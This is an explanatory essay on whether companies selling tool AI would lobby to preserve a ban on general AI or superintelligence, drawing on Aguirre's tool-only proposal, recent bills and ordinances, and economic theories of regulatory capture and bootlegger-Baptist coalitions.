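# Would tool-AI companies lobby to keep a ban on general AI?

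## What is a tool-only regime, and which firms would live under it?

A tool-only regime is a set of laws that permits artificial intelligence (AI) that people direct and control, but prohibits AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work on its own as well as a human expert. Researchers, campaigners and legislators put forward proposals roughly like this in 2025 and 2026, mainly because they fear that people could not control the prohibited systems and that losing control could end in catastrophe. Such a rule would also leave a large AI industry in business while keeping a rival product, possibly a better and cheaper one, off the market. Companies in that industry might then want to keep the rule for commercial reasons, whether or not the safety argument still held. Would they lobby for it, and could their interest merge with the sincere worries of the people who proposed it?

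### Three properties and their overlap

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded and runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, has worked out one version of a tool-only regime in detail. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) first objects to the common description of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "human-level" AI. Humans differ enormously at any given task, and a machine can be far better than them at arithmetic and well below them at something else. He instead uses three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks, or more plainly, capability.

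Each property comes in degrees, and Aguirre gives a rough test for when a system is strong in it. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or take complicated real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots meet this test, but GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, does not. Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks for which the developer never deliberately trained the system. GPT-4 has it, while AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, does not. To have strong capability, a system must match human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold meets this standard, but Aguirre judged that GPT-4 did not.

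The properties can overlap, which gives seven regions, most of them with familiar examples:

| Strong in | Example | Place in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy only | An auction-bidding bot | Tool AI |
| Generality only | A small language model | Tool AI |
| Capability only | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program | Tool AI |
| Autonomy and generality | A trustworthy but limited personal assistant | Tool AI, under heavier rules |
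| Autonomy and capability | A self-driving car | Tool AI, under heavier rules |
| Generality and capability | MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned many different games without their rules | Tool AI, under heavier rules |
| All three | None in March 2025 | General AI, the target of the ban |

(The car needs a caveat. Aguirre describes it only as narrow and autonomous, and it belongs beside the capable systems to the extent that it drives as well as a skilled human.)

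General AI is the bottom row: a system that combines all three properties at or above the level of human experts. Aguirre calls this "full" AGI and defines it as performing essentially all human cognitive tasks as well as the top experts do, which no single person could. Superintelligence goes further, exceeding human ability in most or all domains. In March 2025 Aguirre knew of no system in the overlap of the three properties, but he observed that AI companies were already heading there by building general models that act for their users. He also concedes that the regions are not sharply separated. Pushing hard on one property tends to raise the other two, and it may be hard to build a very general and very capable model that nobody can easily make autonomous.

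Tool AI is any AI that lacks at least one of the three properties and stays under human direction. Aguirre considers the second condition as important as the first. He wants people to make the key decisions, and where a system acts alone, he wants its maker to state the probability that it will overstep its limits and give a reason to believe the number, as engineers publish failure rates for other safety-critical machines. He would also allow companies to combine several tools into a larger system that is general and capable as a whole, so long as humans can follow and control what the parts are doing. He compares tools, which can still do harm, to a chainsaw, and AI with all three properties to a pet tiger.

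The law he proposes gets stricter as a system becomes strong in more of the three properties, so it is less absolute than the word "ban" suggests. A developer could train a system strong in one property without permission, though regulators might want a safety case (a written argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its use) before release. For a system strong in two, the developer would register the training with a national authority and later submit to independent audits as well. For a system strong in all three, the authority would have to approve a safety and security plan before training began, and release would require guarantees of control, including an off-switch that nobody can remove. The law would also cap computing power at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²⁰ a second when the model runs. Nobody could get a licence to exceed the cap until governments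 agreed internationally to lift it. The big models of the time had used about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in training.

So general AI below the cap could be permitted, at least on paper. Aguirre still describes the package as a prohibition on full AGI and superintelligence, because he does not expect anyone to get permission soon. Developers of such systems would face strict liability, meaning they would answer for harm even if nobody could prove them at fault, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. He expects and hopes that companies would respond by not developing full AGI until they could make it controllable.

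A great deal of AI would remain legal. Aguirre thinks that tool AI would still be "an enormous industry", with heavy demand for specialised chips and with developers spending their money on making smaller systems better and more varied. Some of the most impressive systems are already small. AlphaFold, for example, used about one hundred-thousandth of the computation behind GPT-4. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thinks that models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of strong growth without any larger successor. Aguirre is advocating for this regime, and nobody has tested these figures. He admits that it would delay cures and other discoveries. But the forecast only has to be roughly right to matter for lobbying, since any firm with healthy revenue under the rule can afford to defend it.

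### How much a ban covers, and how long it lasts

Some proposals would prohibit only superintelligence. One is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter released on 22 October 2025. The Associated Press described it as aimed at companies like Google, OpenAI and Meta (O'Brien, 2025). Its early signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Prince Harry and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon. The organisers favour tools, and the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), presents controllable AI for health, energy and education as the alternative.

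A ban on full AGI and a ban on superintelligence are closer than their names suggest, and how close depends on how superintelligence is defined. Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the preamble to the statement uses "essentially all", which is a much higher bar. Under Hardin's definition, Aguirre's full AGI very nearly qualifies as superintelligence. Under the preamble's definition, a lab could still legally sell an autonomous, general system that only matched human experts, which would be enough to compete with a company that sells, say, software for reviewing contracts.

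The signatories want the prohibition to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", since in his view it only asks for adequate safety measures first. Aguirre's plan is also conditional, though less explicitly. He would let an international agency raise the computing cap once developers could offer something like provable guarantees of safety, and he allows that humanity might one day choose to build a controllable AGI.

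A permanent ban, unlike a pause, has no condition that would end it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, includes both. Its prohibition on superintelligence would be permanent, while its pause on other advanced AI would end once a new federal department had set safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In Bloomington, Indiana, a councilmember tried to make a ban nearly impossible to repeal. The city's draft ordinance against superintelligence required 95 percent of eligible voters to agree before anyone could undo it, but the council struck out that clause, as Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026) recounts.

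A firm that wanted to keep a permanent ban would have to defeat bills to repeal it. Under a conditional ban, it could instead argue that the conditions had not yet been met, and frame that argument as a concern for safety. The 2025 statement does not specify who would decide whether enough scientists agree or whether the public has been persuaded, so both points would be easy to dispute.

### Four kinds of firm

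The most useful way to distinguish the companies that would live under a tool-only regime is by whose model each one runs.

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. Aguirre points out that these three and Elon Musk's xAI were founded specifically to develop AGI, and that Meta and Microsoft have since adopted much the same aim. A ban would therefore outlaw what these companies aim to build. It would not close them down, because they could still sell assistants like GPT-4, which are tools by Aguirre's definition.

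A narrow-tool firm with its own models trains and sells AI for one bounded task or profession, such as reading medical scans or steering cars. The rule would usually pose little threat to such a firm, since its models are specialised and often small. Under Aguirre's plan, a developer at least a factor of ten below the computing cap could escape strict liability just by supplying credible estimates of the computation it had used.

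Other narrow-tool firms rent a general model from a frontier lab and add their own data, instructions and interface. The customer may never notice that the model belongs to someone else. A start-up that checks contracts for law offices could work this way. Under Aguirre's accounting rules, if a firm adapts a lab's model with further training, the lab's computation counts towards the firm's total. If it trains a small model on the output of a large one, the large one's computation counts too. So a firm that rents its model could not easily pass for a small developer, and it could rent only what the law let the lab run. It might also share the lab's legal risk, because Aguirre wants liability for general AI to be joint, so that it reaches every party responsible for the product. If the lab crossed the legal limit, the firm could be one of those parties.

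Another group is older software and professional-service companies that add AI to something customers were already buying. Examples include a publisher of accounting programs that builds in an assistant and a law firm that drafts with AI and bills for the advice. Whether they rent a model or train one, AI is only part of what they sell, and general AI might take over their existing business altogether. Aguirre suspects that many companies have not noticed that they face this risk.

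This sorting of firms is rough, and it fits lines of business better than whole companies. Google sold office software long before it sold AI assistants, and its DeepMind lab produced AlphaFold while pursuing its declared mission of building general intelligence. When such a company lobbies, its divisions may want different things from the same law.

### A law that nobody has yet lived under

No national ban on general AI or superintelligence is in force. Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom have introduced bills against superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). In November 2026 the two American bills were still in congressional committees, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

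Bloomington came closest. Early that month, its council passed the ordinance, which bans technology that vastly outperforms any human and improves itself autonomously. Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote it, told Indiana Public Media that the city could not currently enforce it because experts disagree about where the threshold lies. He said he mainly wanted to push higher levels of government to act. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, likened it to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong". Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed the measure on 19 November. Askins (2026), in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*, noted that six council votes on 2 December could override the veto. An override would revive a law that its own author considers unenforceable for now, so a tool-AI company could hardly profit from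 it as a market barrier.

No firm has yet earned money behind a ban on general AI, so every claim about whether tool-AI firms would lobby to keep one is a prediction. Economic theory gives reasons why a firm might pay to keep a competitor's product illegal. Older industries have also fought to keep rivals restricted, including dairy farmers against margarine, broadcasters against cable television and taxi owners against ride-hailing. AI companies already lobby, though mostly on rules that fall well short of a ban. The historical cases are the most concrete evidence, but they differ from a ban on general AI because the fear that general AI could escape human control has no serious parallel in a case like margarine, which threatened dairy farmers' livelihoods.

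## Why would a firm pay to keep a rival's product illegal?

Suppose a company sells software that checks contracts under a lawyer's direction, and a general AI that could do the lawyer's whole job for less is banned. Part of the company's profit comes from making good software, and the rest comes from the ban. Economists call the second part rent, which is profit a firm earns only because a rule keeps competitors out. If the company would lose $10 million of rent without the ban, it could sensibly spend almost that much to keep the ban in place, provided it was sure the spending would work.

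In *The theory of economic regulation*, the University of Chicago economist George Stigler (1971) built a general theory on this kind of reasoning. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly to its benefit, whereas many economists at the time assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. He pictured a market in which political parties supply rules and industries provide votes and resources in return, such as campaign contributions or a businessman's time heading a fund-raising committee.

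### Why industries ask for restrictions

Stigler thought an industry could want four things from a government: cash, limits on new competitors, fixed prices, and rules that hold back substitutes or encourage products sold alongside its own. The drawback of cash is that it attracts newcomers who claim a share. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The oil industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if it hadn't had to split the money with new refiners drawn in by the subsidy.

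A ban on general AI would restrict a substitute for tool AI. Stigler mentioned butter producers, who wanted to suppress margarine, but he tested the idea on railways and trucks. Trucks began carrying freight between cities in the 1920s, and by the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

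Stigler then compared weight limits across the states. Trucks competed best on short journeys, so they threatened railways most in states where the average rail haul was short. Limits tended to be stricter in those states, and looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. Together, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This pattern would be expected if railways had influenced the rules, but a correlation cannot show what their lobbyists did.

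A firm protected from a substitute can still lose its extra profit to new firms selling the same product. Stigler made this point about tariffs, which keep out foreign goods but let new domestic producers enter and compete the extra profit away, unless the industry depends on something scarce, such as land with oil under it. A ban on general AI would have the same weakness. If anyone could start a contract-checking company, new ones would keep appearing until prices fell and most of the extra profit was gone. The extra profit would last only for firms with something that newcomers could not easily get, such as exclusive data or a licence to sell to hospitals. These firms would gain the most from defending the ban. They might also want limits on new tool firms, which would fit Stigler's general hypothesis that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

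### What a longer ban is worth

How much an industry should spend on defending a ban depends on how long it expects the ban to last. Suppose a tool industry earns an extra $400 million a year because general AI is illegal. The industry discounts future profits at 10 percent a year, and each year there is a 20 percent chance that legislators will repeal the ban, which would end the extra profit for good.

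Suppose that the profit arrives at the end of each year and that a repeal takes effect only after that. The first $400 million is then worth about $364 million today. The next $400 million is worth only about $264 million, because it is two years away and has an 80 percent chance of arriving. The series keeps shrinking, and its total has a simple formula:

present value = yearly rent ÷ (discount rate + yearly chance of repeal)

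This gives a present value of 400 ÷ (0.10 + 0.20), or $1,333 million. If lobbying cuts the yearly chance of repeal to 10 percent, the present value rises to $2,000 million, so the lobbying is worth $667 million to the industry.

| Yearly chance of repeal | Present value of the rent | Gain from cutting the chance by ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1,000 million | $333 million |
| 20% | $1,333 million | $667 million |
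| 10% | $2,000 million | $2,000 million |
| 0% | $4,000 million | – |

Cutting the risk of repeal by a given amount is worth more to a protected industry when the ban is already fairly safe. A clause that made repeal almost impossible, like the one Bloomington's council removed from its ordinance, could therefore be worth a great deal to that industry.

The calculation assumes that a single campaign lowers the risk permanently. If the industry had to campaign again every year, it could still afford to spend up to a third of its yearly rent to keep the chance of repeal at 10 percent. The calculation also assumes that the $400 million never shrinks, but it would shrink if new tool firms could easily enter.

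### Who pays for the campaign

Now suppose the industry consists of five equal firms and the campaign costs $200 million. Each firm gains $133 million from the campaign before costs. A firm that paid the whole bill would lose $67 million, so none of them acts alone. If a trade association collected $40 million from each, every firm would come out $93 million ahead. But a firm would do better still by free-riding, paying nothing while the other four paid $50 million each. If every firm waits for the others, nobody lobbies, even though all five want to keep the ban.

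Free-riding is less of a problem when one firm is large. In the example, a firm with more than 30 percent of the industry would gain more than $200 million and could pay for the campaign by itself. Stigler conjectured that concentrated industries can put more resources into lobbying for this kind of reason, but he admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave. An association can also sell its members something useful, such as training, and lobby with the proceeds. Stigler credited this explanation to the economists Thomas Moore and Mancur Olson, and noted that nobody had tested it.

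Large AI companies may already have solved much of the problem. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes most new AI regulation, points out that they have paid the fixed costs of organising politically and have built influence with lawmakers. Many smaller firms have not, and entrepreneurs who haven't entered the market yet cannot organise at all. This would help established tool-AI firms against future makers of general AI, but less so if those makers were OpenAI or Google, which also employ lobbyists.

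The public has a much worse free-rider problem than the industry does. The usual source for this point is Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). As Dickinson (2026) summarises it in *Law Proofing the Future*, an interest spread thinly across the voting public will not motivate people enough to compete with the narrow interest of a regulated industry. Suppose the ban costs consumers $400 million a year, or about $3 for each of 130 million households. Few people would spend an evening reading a bill to save $3, let alone join a campaign. The true cost would be higher than the industry's gain, because some customers would go without a product they would have bought, but even a loss of $30 per household would not motivate many people to organise.

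Stigler added that voters choose between parties with positions on hundreds of issues. A politician who denied ten big industries their favours would face ten well-funded opponents at the next election, while most of the voters she had helped wouldn't know it. Dickinson, a law professor who is sceptical of technology-specific laws, applies the argument to AI and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to constrain them.

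The argument is weaker when the customers are organised. Stigler found some sign of this in occupational licensing, which raises the price of a service by keeping people out of the trade. Veterinarians serve a well-defined group, livestock farmers, and states with more livestock per rural resident licensed them later. But he called his results across eleven occupations "not robust", since more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. If he was right about the farmers, hospital chains and insurers that expected to save millions with general AI would be harder to ignore than households losing $3.

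### Why politicians stop short of full protection

Stigler wrote as if one group wins the political contest and collects the benefits. Sam Peltzman, his colleague at Chicago, thought that a politician who wanted votes would rarely give any industry everything it asked for. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), Peltzman applied this idea to a regulator who sets a price. High prices lose votes among consumers, while high profits win support from producers. Profits rise with the price up to the level a monopolist would choose, then fall.

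At the monopolist's price, the profit curve is flat. A tiny price cut therefore costs producers almost nothing, but it still pleases consumers, so the regulator makes the cut. Each further cut costs producers more. The regulator stops when the votes gained from consumers by a cut that costs producers one dollar just equal the votes lost through that dollar of lower profit. With *M* for the regulator's majority, *p* for the price and π for profit, the condition is:

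−(∂*M*/∂*p*) ÷ (∂π/∂*p*) = ∂*M*/∂π

Both sides are positive only if profit is still rising with the price, so the regulated price must be below the monopolist's. Producers get full protection only if consumers don't resist a slightly higher price at all.

A ban is harder to adjust than a price, but legislators could still compromise. They might let a few laboratories use general AI for medical research, or cap what tool firms charge public hospitals. Peltzman showed that a regulator can gain by favouring some consumers and even by taxing some producers. If his reasoning applies to bans, a tool industry that lobbied for a complete and permanent ban should expect to get one with exceptions. He also expected regulators to favour producers more in depressions and consumers more in booms, so a struggling tool industry might find it easier to keep its ban than a thriving one would.

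This brake may work poorly on a ban. Consumers in Peltzman's model react to prices they can see. People under a tool-only regime might never see the product they were missing or know what it would have cost, and they would then have little to complain about. The brake would be stronger if another country allowed general AI and people could compare.

### Making the rival expensive

A firm can also profit from a rule that leaves its rival in business but raises the rival's costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until a smaller one gives up. Predatory pricing loses money at once and may never recover it, whereas raising a rival's costs quickly makes the rival produce less, so the firm can raise its own price or sell more straight away. The strategy can also be cheap, since a compulsory product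 standard, for instance, may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wanted it.

Salop and Scheffman modelled an industry with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. A rule that raises costs benefits the dominant firm if the price it can get for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. Say a testing requirement adds $10 to the fringe's cost of producing one more unit, and $3 a unit to the dominant firm's costs. If the market price rises by $6, the dominant firm makes an extra $3 on every unit. But if customers can easily switch to alternatives or do without the product, the price might rise by only $2, and the firm would make $1 less on every unit.

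Peltzman argued that a safety rule may do more good than harm and still reduce competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his later examples. Companies must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it in the United States, and large firms can afford this far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but its compliance costs led many smaller banks to close or sell up.

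If the ban were repealed, tool-AI firms could still ask for audits, insurance and licensing fees that only developers of general AI would have to pay for. But in Salop and Scheffman's model the dominant firm wants the rule, whereas the makers of general AI might well be larger than most tool firms and better able to afford a costly licence. Expensive conditions would then protect a small tool firm much less than a ban would, which gives it a reason to defend the ban itself.

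### Owners who bought in late

Protection can outlast the unusual profits that made firms want it. In *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975), the economist Gordon Tullock asked why many government programmes that seem designed to help an industry leave its members doing no better than normal. He suggested that the people in the industry when a programme begins make a one-time gain because their businesses become more valuable. Later buyers pay for that added value in the purchase price, so they earn only an ordinary return. Ending the programme would still cause the current owners large losses.

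In the example with five firms, each firm earns $80 million of rent a year. With a 10 percent discount rate and a 10 percent yearly chance of repeal, that rent is worth $400 million. Suppose the founders of one firm sell it, and the buyer pays an extra $400 million because of the ban. The buyer earns 20 percent a year on that sum, but half of this only offsets the 10 percent yearly chance of losing the $400 million. The expected return is 10 percent, which the buyer could have earned elsewhere. If legislators then repealed the ban, the buyer would lose $400 million and the founders would keep what they were paid.

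So a company that never asked for a ban, and earns no special profit under it, could still fight hard to keep it. Its owners could also win sympathy, since they paid a fair price under the law at the time. *Transitional gains and rent extraction* (Holcombe, 2019) describes the trap in terms of an asset that people must own to get the rent, such as a taxi medallion, the permit that many cities required for a cab. A tool-only regime might not create any such permit, in which case the value would be mostly in the shares of companies that newcomers could not easily copy. Without some barrier to new tool firms, there would be little rent to build into the share price, and the trap would not arise.

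### Protection that ended anyway

Two of Stigler's example industries lost their protection within a decade. When he wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let anyone start a new major airline since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies had been falling for decades, even though they carried far more freight and more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived each year. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and most of trucking in 1980. On Stigler's account, the firms in both industries should have kept their protection, because a few firms had a lot to lose and a very large number of customers each had only a little to gain.

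*The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform* (Noll, 2016) attributes the deregulation of the late 1970s in large measure to economic policy research, and observes that reform slowed dramatically in the early 1980s. A theory in which politicians respond to votes and money does not easily explain why research would have this effect. One possible reply is that regulation can waste so much that little rent remains to defend, so even the protected firms stop fighting for it. That may be true, but it is easier to apply in hindsight than to use to predict when deregulation will happen. *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (Peltzman, 1989) revisited the theory after these changes. Even in 1976, Peltzman had admitted that his model did not explain why governments had been so slow to regulate many retail and manufacturing markets.

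Firms also often lobby to get rid of regulation. Moss and Carpenter think this is now considerably more common than lobbying for barriers against competitors. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, their conclusion to a volume of studies on regulatory capture (the steering of a rule towards an industry's interest and away from the public's), connects the change with the growth of health, safety and environmental rules, which impose costs across many industries. A tool-only regime would be different because it would put the heaviest burden on someone else's product. But under a plan like Aguirre's, some tool firms would have to register their training and submit to audits. Such a firm might lobby both to keep the ban on general AI and to weaken the rules on its own models.

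The evidence on capture is thinner than Stigler's confident phrasing suggests. In *Regulatory Capture* (2006), Dal Bó reviewed the theoretical and empirical research, with an emphasis on utilities such as electricity, and concluded that "empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of regulatory capture is scarce". Moss and Carpenter later considered this still broadly correct, though less so than before. They suspect that capture bad enough to make a regulation do more harm than good is quite rare.

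It is hard to tell from prices or profits whether companies have captured their regulators. The economist Jarrell found in 1978 that prices had fallen more slowly in American states that began regulating electric utilities before 1917, and took this as a sign of capture. *Capture or contract?* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012) offers another explanation. A power company has to invest in equipment that it cannot use for anything else, and a city can then force its prices down. State regulation may have protected that investment more credibly than contracts with individual cities did, and slowly falling prices could have been part of the arrangement. Similarly, if tool-AI companies made large profits under a ban, this could mean that their lobbying had kept the ban in place, or that legislators had kept it for safety reasons and the companies happened to benefit.

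## How do safety advocates and protected firms come to ask for the same rule?

Legislators sometimes keep a rule for moral or safety reasons with the help of companies that profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle called the two sides of such a coalition "bootleggers and Baptists", after the supporters of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists backed the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because bars and liquor stores had to close that day.

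In 1976 Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, where he reviewed proposed federal regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many already knew it. He was more surprised that people from the regulated industries didn't always oppose expensive rules, and that some worried he and his colleagues would get rid of those rules. This experience led him to conclude, in a short 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, that industries want protection from competition and technological change, and that a carefully designed rule can provide it while seeming only to serve the public.

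### What each side brings

The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, and the bootleggers supply money. A campaigner may move on to another cause, but a firm that earns rent from a rule every year has a motive to keep paying, because it could lose that rent in any year. Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions are enough on their own. He offered this as a footnote to Stigler and Peltzman, whose theories did little to explain why public-interest arguments matter if interest groups decide the outcome.

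Baptists also watch for violations, so the bootleggers don't have to. If general AI were illegal, safety researchers would probably look for hidden projects and report them, and a company that sells contract-checking software would benefit without paying for the search. Regulators have their own reasons to like such a rule. Yandle thought regulators try to avoid mistakes, enforcement costs and trouble with legislators, and a simple rule that applies to everyone helps with at least the first two.

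The two groups want different things when it comes to details. Baptists might support a ban on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers would support only a ban on Sunday sales. Likewise, the contract-checking company would want general AI kept off the market, but it would have no commercial reason to want less AI in law offices.

Yandle gave an example in 1999 that resembles a tool-only regime. Companies with permits to sell approved insecticides benefit when environmental groups oppose rules that would make it easier for new substitutes to enter the market, even though some substitutes are less risky. If someone built a general AI that people could control, campaigners who remained cautious would help tool firms in the same way.

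The Sunday story is an illustration, and Yandle's 1983 article does not document any lobbying by bootleggers. Richard McKenzie, a former colleague of Yandle's, recalls in Boudreaux and Meiners's *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle* (2020) that people in Georgia, where Yandle grew up, commonly talked about bootleggers supporting the churches' campaigns. McKenzie was disappointed to find only a passing reference to this history when he reread the article. He also remembers colleagues asking what was wrong with an argument that seemed "too neat and settled".

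### From strangers to partners

The two groups do not have to meet. In a 2014 book, Yandle and Adam C. Smith, a present-day economist, distinguished four forms of coalition. Carolina Journal's *Bootleggers, Baptists Cause Economic Losses* and the John Locke Foundation's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the Growth of Social Regulation* (2015) both summarise them. The AI examples in the last column are hypothetical.

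| Form | Relation between the groups | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | They pursue the same goal separately | A contract-checking company and a safety charity write to the same senator without knowing it |
| Covert | The firm adopts the moral group's language | The company campaigns on the risk of human extinction |
| Cooperative | The firm directly supports the moral group | The company donates to the charity |
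| Coordinated | Political leaders organise both groups | The senator's office recruits the company and the charity to back a bill |

A coalition can move from one form towards another. In 1998, members of Congress from oil-producing areas were attacking a subsidy for ethanol, a fuel made from corn. The National Corn Growers Association and the Renewable Fuels Association celebrated Earth Day together by promoting ethanol as a remedy for global warming. The agriculture secretary, Dan Glickman, made the same argument, and an official at the Environmental Protection Agency told an ethanol conference that the agency and the industry could do more together on climate. The subsidy survived. Yandle credits the appeal to climate fears, but the sequence of events alone does not rule out that the corn states simply had enough votes.

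### How the positions could merge in AI

The R Street Institute thinks that AI safety is especially open to this kind of coalition. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere, and that a firm may join them because it shares their concerns. Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), as Dickinson summarises it, gives three reasons why AI is prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. These conditions would make it easier for a coalition to form, but they are not evidence that one has.

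Safety advocates and protected firms could come to ask for the same rule because they rely on the same expert evidence. An official deciding whether general AI was still too dangerous would need test results, and tool firms might employ many of the people able to produce them. A firm could influence the evidence without falsifying anything, by funding only research on the dangers of its rival's product.

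The American timber company Weyerhaeuser did something like this in the early 1990s, when courts and regulators restricted logging to protect the northern spotted owl. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Yandle quotes, the company hired wildlife biologists to search for owl habitat outside its own timberland. Weyerhaeuser said it had restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own. The restrictions, which the owls may well have needed, also closed more than five million acres of federal forest, and lumber prices rose sharply. The company earned $86.6 million in the first quarter of 1992, 81 percent more than a year before.

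The evidence on this step for AI is mostly expert opinion. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* draws on 17 interviews with experts about how industry might capture AI policy. Ten named influence over academics and nine named information management, though more named agenda-setting (15) and advocacy (13). The experts worried mainly that companies would get weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasize some goals. A ban that lasted too long could be an example of the last kind, but the interviews do not show that tool firms are seeking one.

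Funding would tie firms and advocates more closely. A firm doesn't need to change a charity's beliefs, because it can donate to one that already agrees with it and pay for more staff. J. F. Shogren modeled this kind of funding in a 1990 article, *The Optimal Subsidization of Baptists by Bootleggers*. It is conjecture that narrow-tool firms would fund a campaign against general AI.

The idea that firms and campaigners would settle on common language for a bill is speculative, but there is a precedent in American air-pollution law. The 1977 Clean Air Act required every new coal-fired power station to install costly scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if it burned clean coal. Low-sulphur coal from the West lost much of its advantage as a result. Eastern producers of dirtier coal welcomed the rule, as did most environmental groups. A tool-AI firm might similarly offer campaigners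 the help of its lobbyists if they backed a definition of general AI that excluded its products. Campaigners might accept because they would rather get part of what they wanted than nothing.

In AI, the best-documented step is firms' use of the advocates' vocabulary. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI systems, and he signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, the research group AI Accountability Lab looked for 27 patterns of corporate influence in 100 articles about AI regulation and counted 249 cases. The articles were published around four political events between 2023 and 2025. This count can show that the patterns are common in the coverage, but not how many rules changed as a result.

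Firms that want less regulation can also use the language of safety. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies present evaluation frameworks, alignment techniques and privacy technologies as answers to public concerns while using them to influence the law. A firm that talks about safety may therefore be asking for a ban, a weaker rule or no rule at all, so the clauses it supports matter more here than what it says about risk.

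### Is a coalition evidence of motive?

Almost any law has both bootleggers, who gain financially from it, and Baptists, who sincerely believe in it. Susan Dudley, who applied the theory to her own years in government in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), considers the pattern universal. If good and bad rules both have such coalitions, finding one behind a ban on general AI would not show whether the ban was good or whether the firms had caused it.

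In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle wrote that Altman's appeal in his Senate testimony might be altruistic, asking "who can know?" He added that a licensing scheme could also give OpenAI a head start in setting standards for everyone else.

Yandle's theory makes some testable predictions. If a rule lasts because it has both kinds of support, it should weaken when the protected firms stop wanting it. Yandle suggested in 1983 that this had happened to AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. New technologies, some invented by the telephone companies themselves, opened fields that regulation barred them from entering, and those fields came to offer more growth than the protected business. A tool-AI firm that learned to build general AI might lose interest in the ban for the same reason.

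Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that this account largely leaves out voters. R Street cites a Pew poll in which 57 percent of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high, and 25 percent rated its benefits as high. If a ban on general AI survived for twenty years, the simplest explanation might be that most people wanted it.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter standard of proof for claims of capture. They compare a typical accusation to a murder inquiry. If neighbours heard a father and son arguing bitterly a few days before the father was killed, the police could reasonably suspect the son, but nobody should convict him on that evidence. Carpenter and Moss think that students of regulation often conclude that capture has occurred on evidence this weak.

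In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railroads' point of view as it aged. Scholars have repeatedly quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it contains only a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome. A leaked memo in which a tool-AI executive hoped to use a ban against competitors would be weak evidence for the same reason.

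Another example is the limit on cotton dust in workplaces. The economist W. Kip Viscusi observed in 1992 that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limit once they had paid to comply. He presumed they now valued the cost as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that rules can also last because of inertia, because American laws are hard to change, or because the public supports them.

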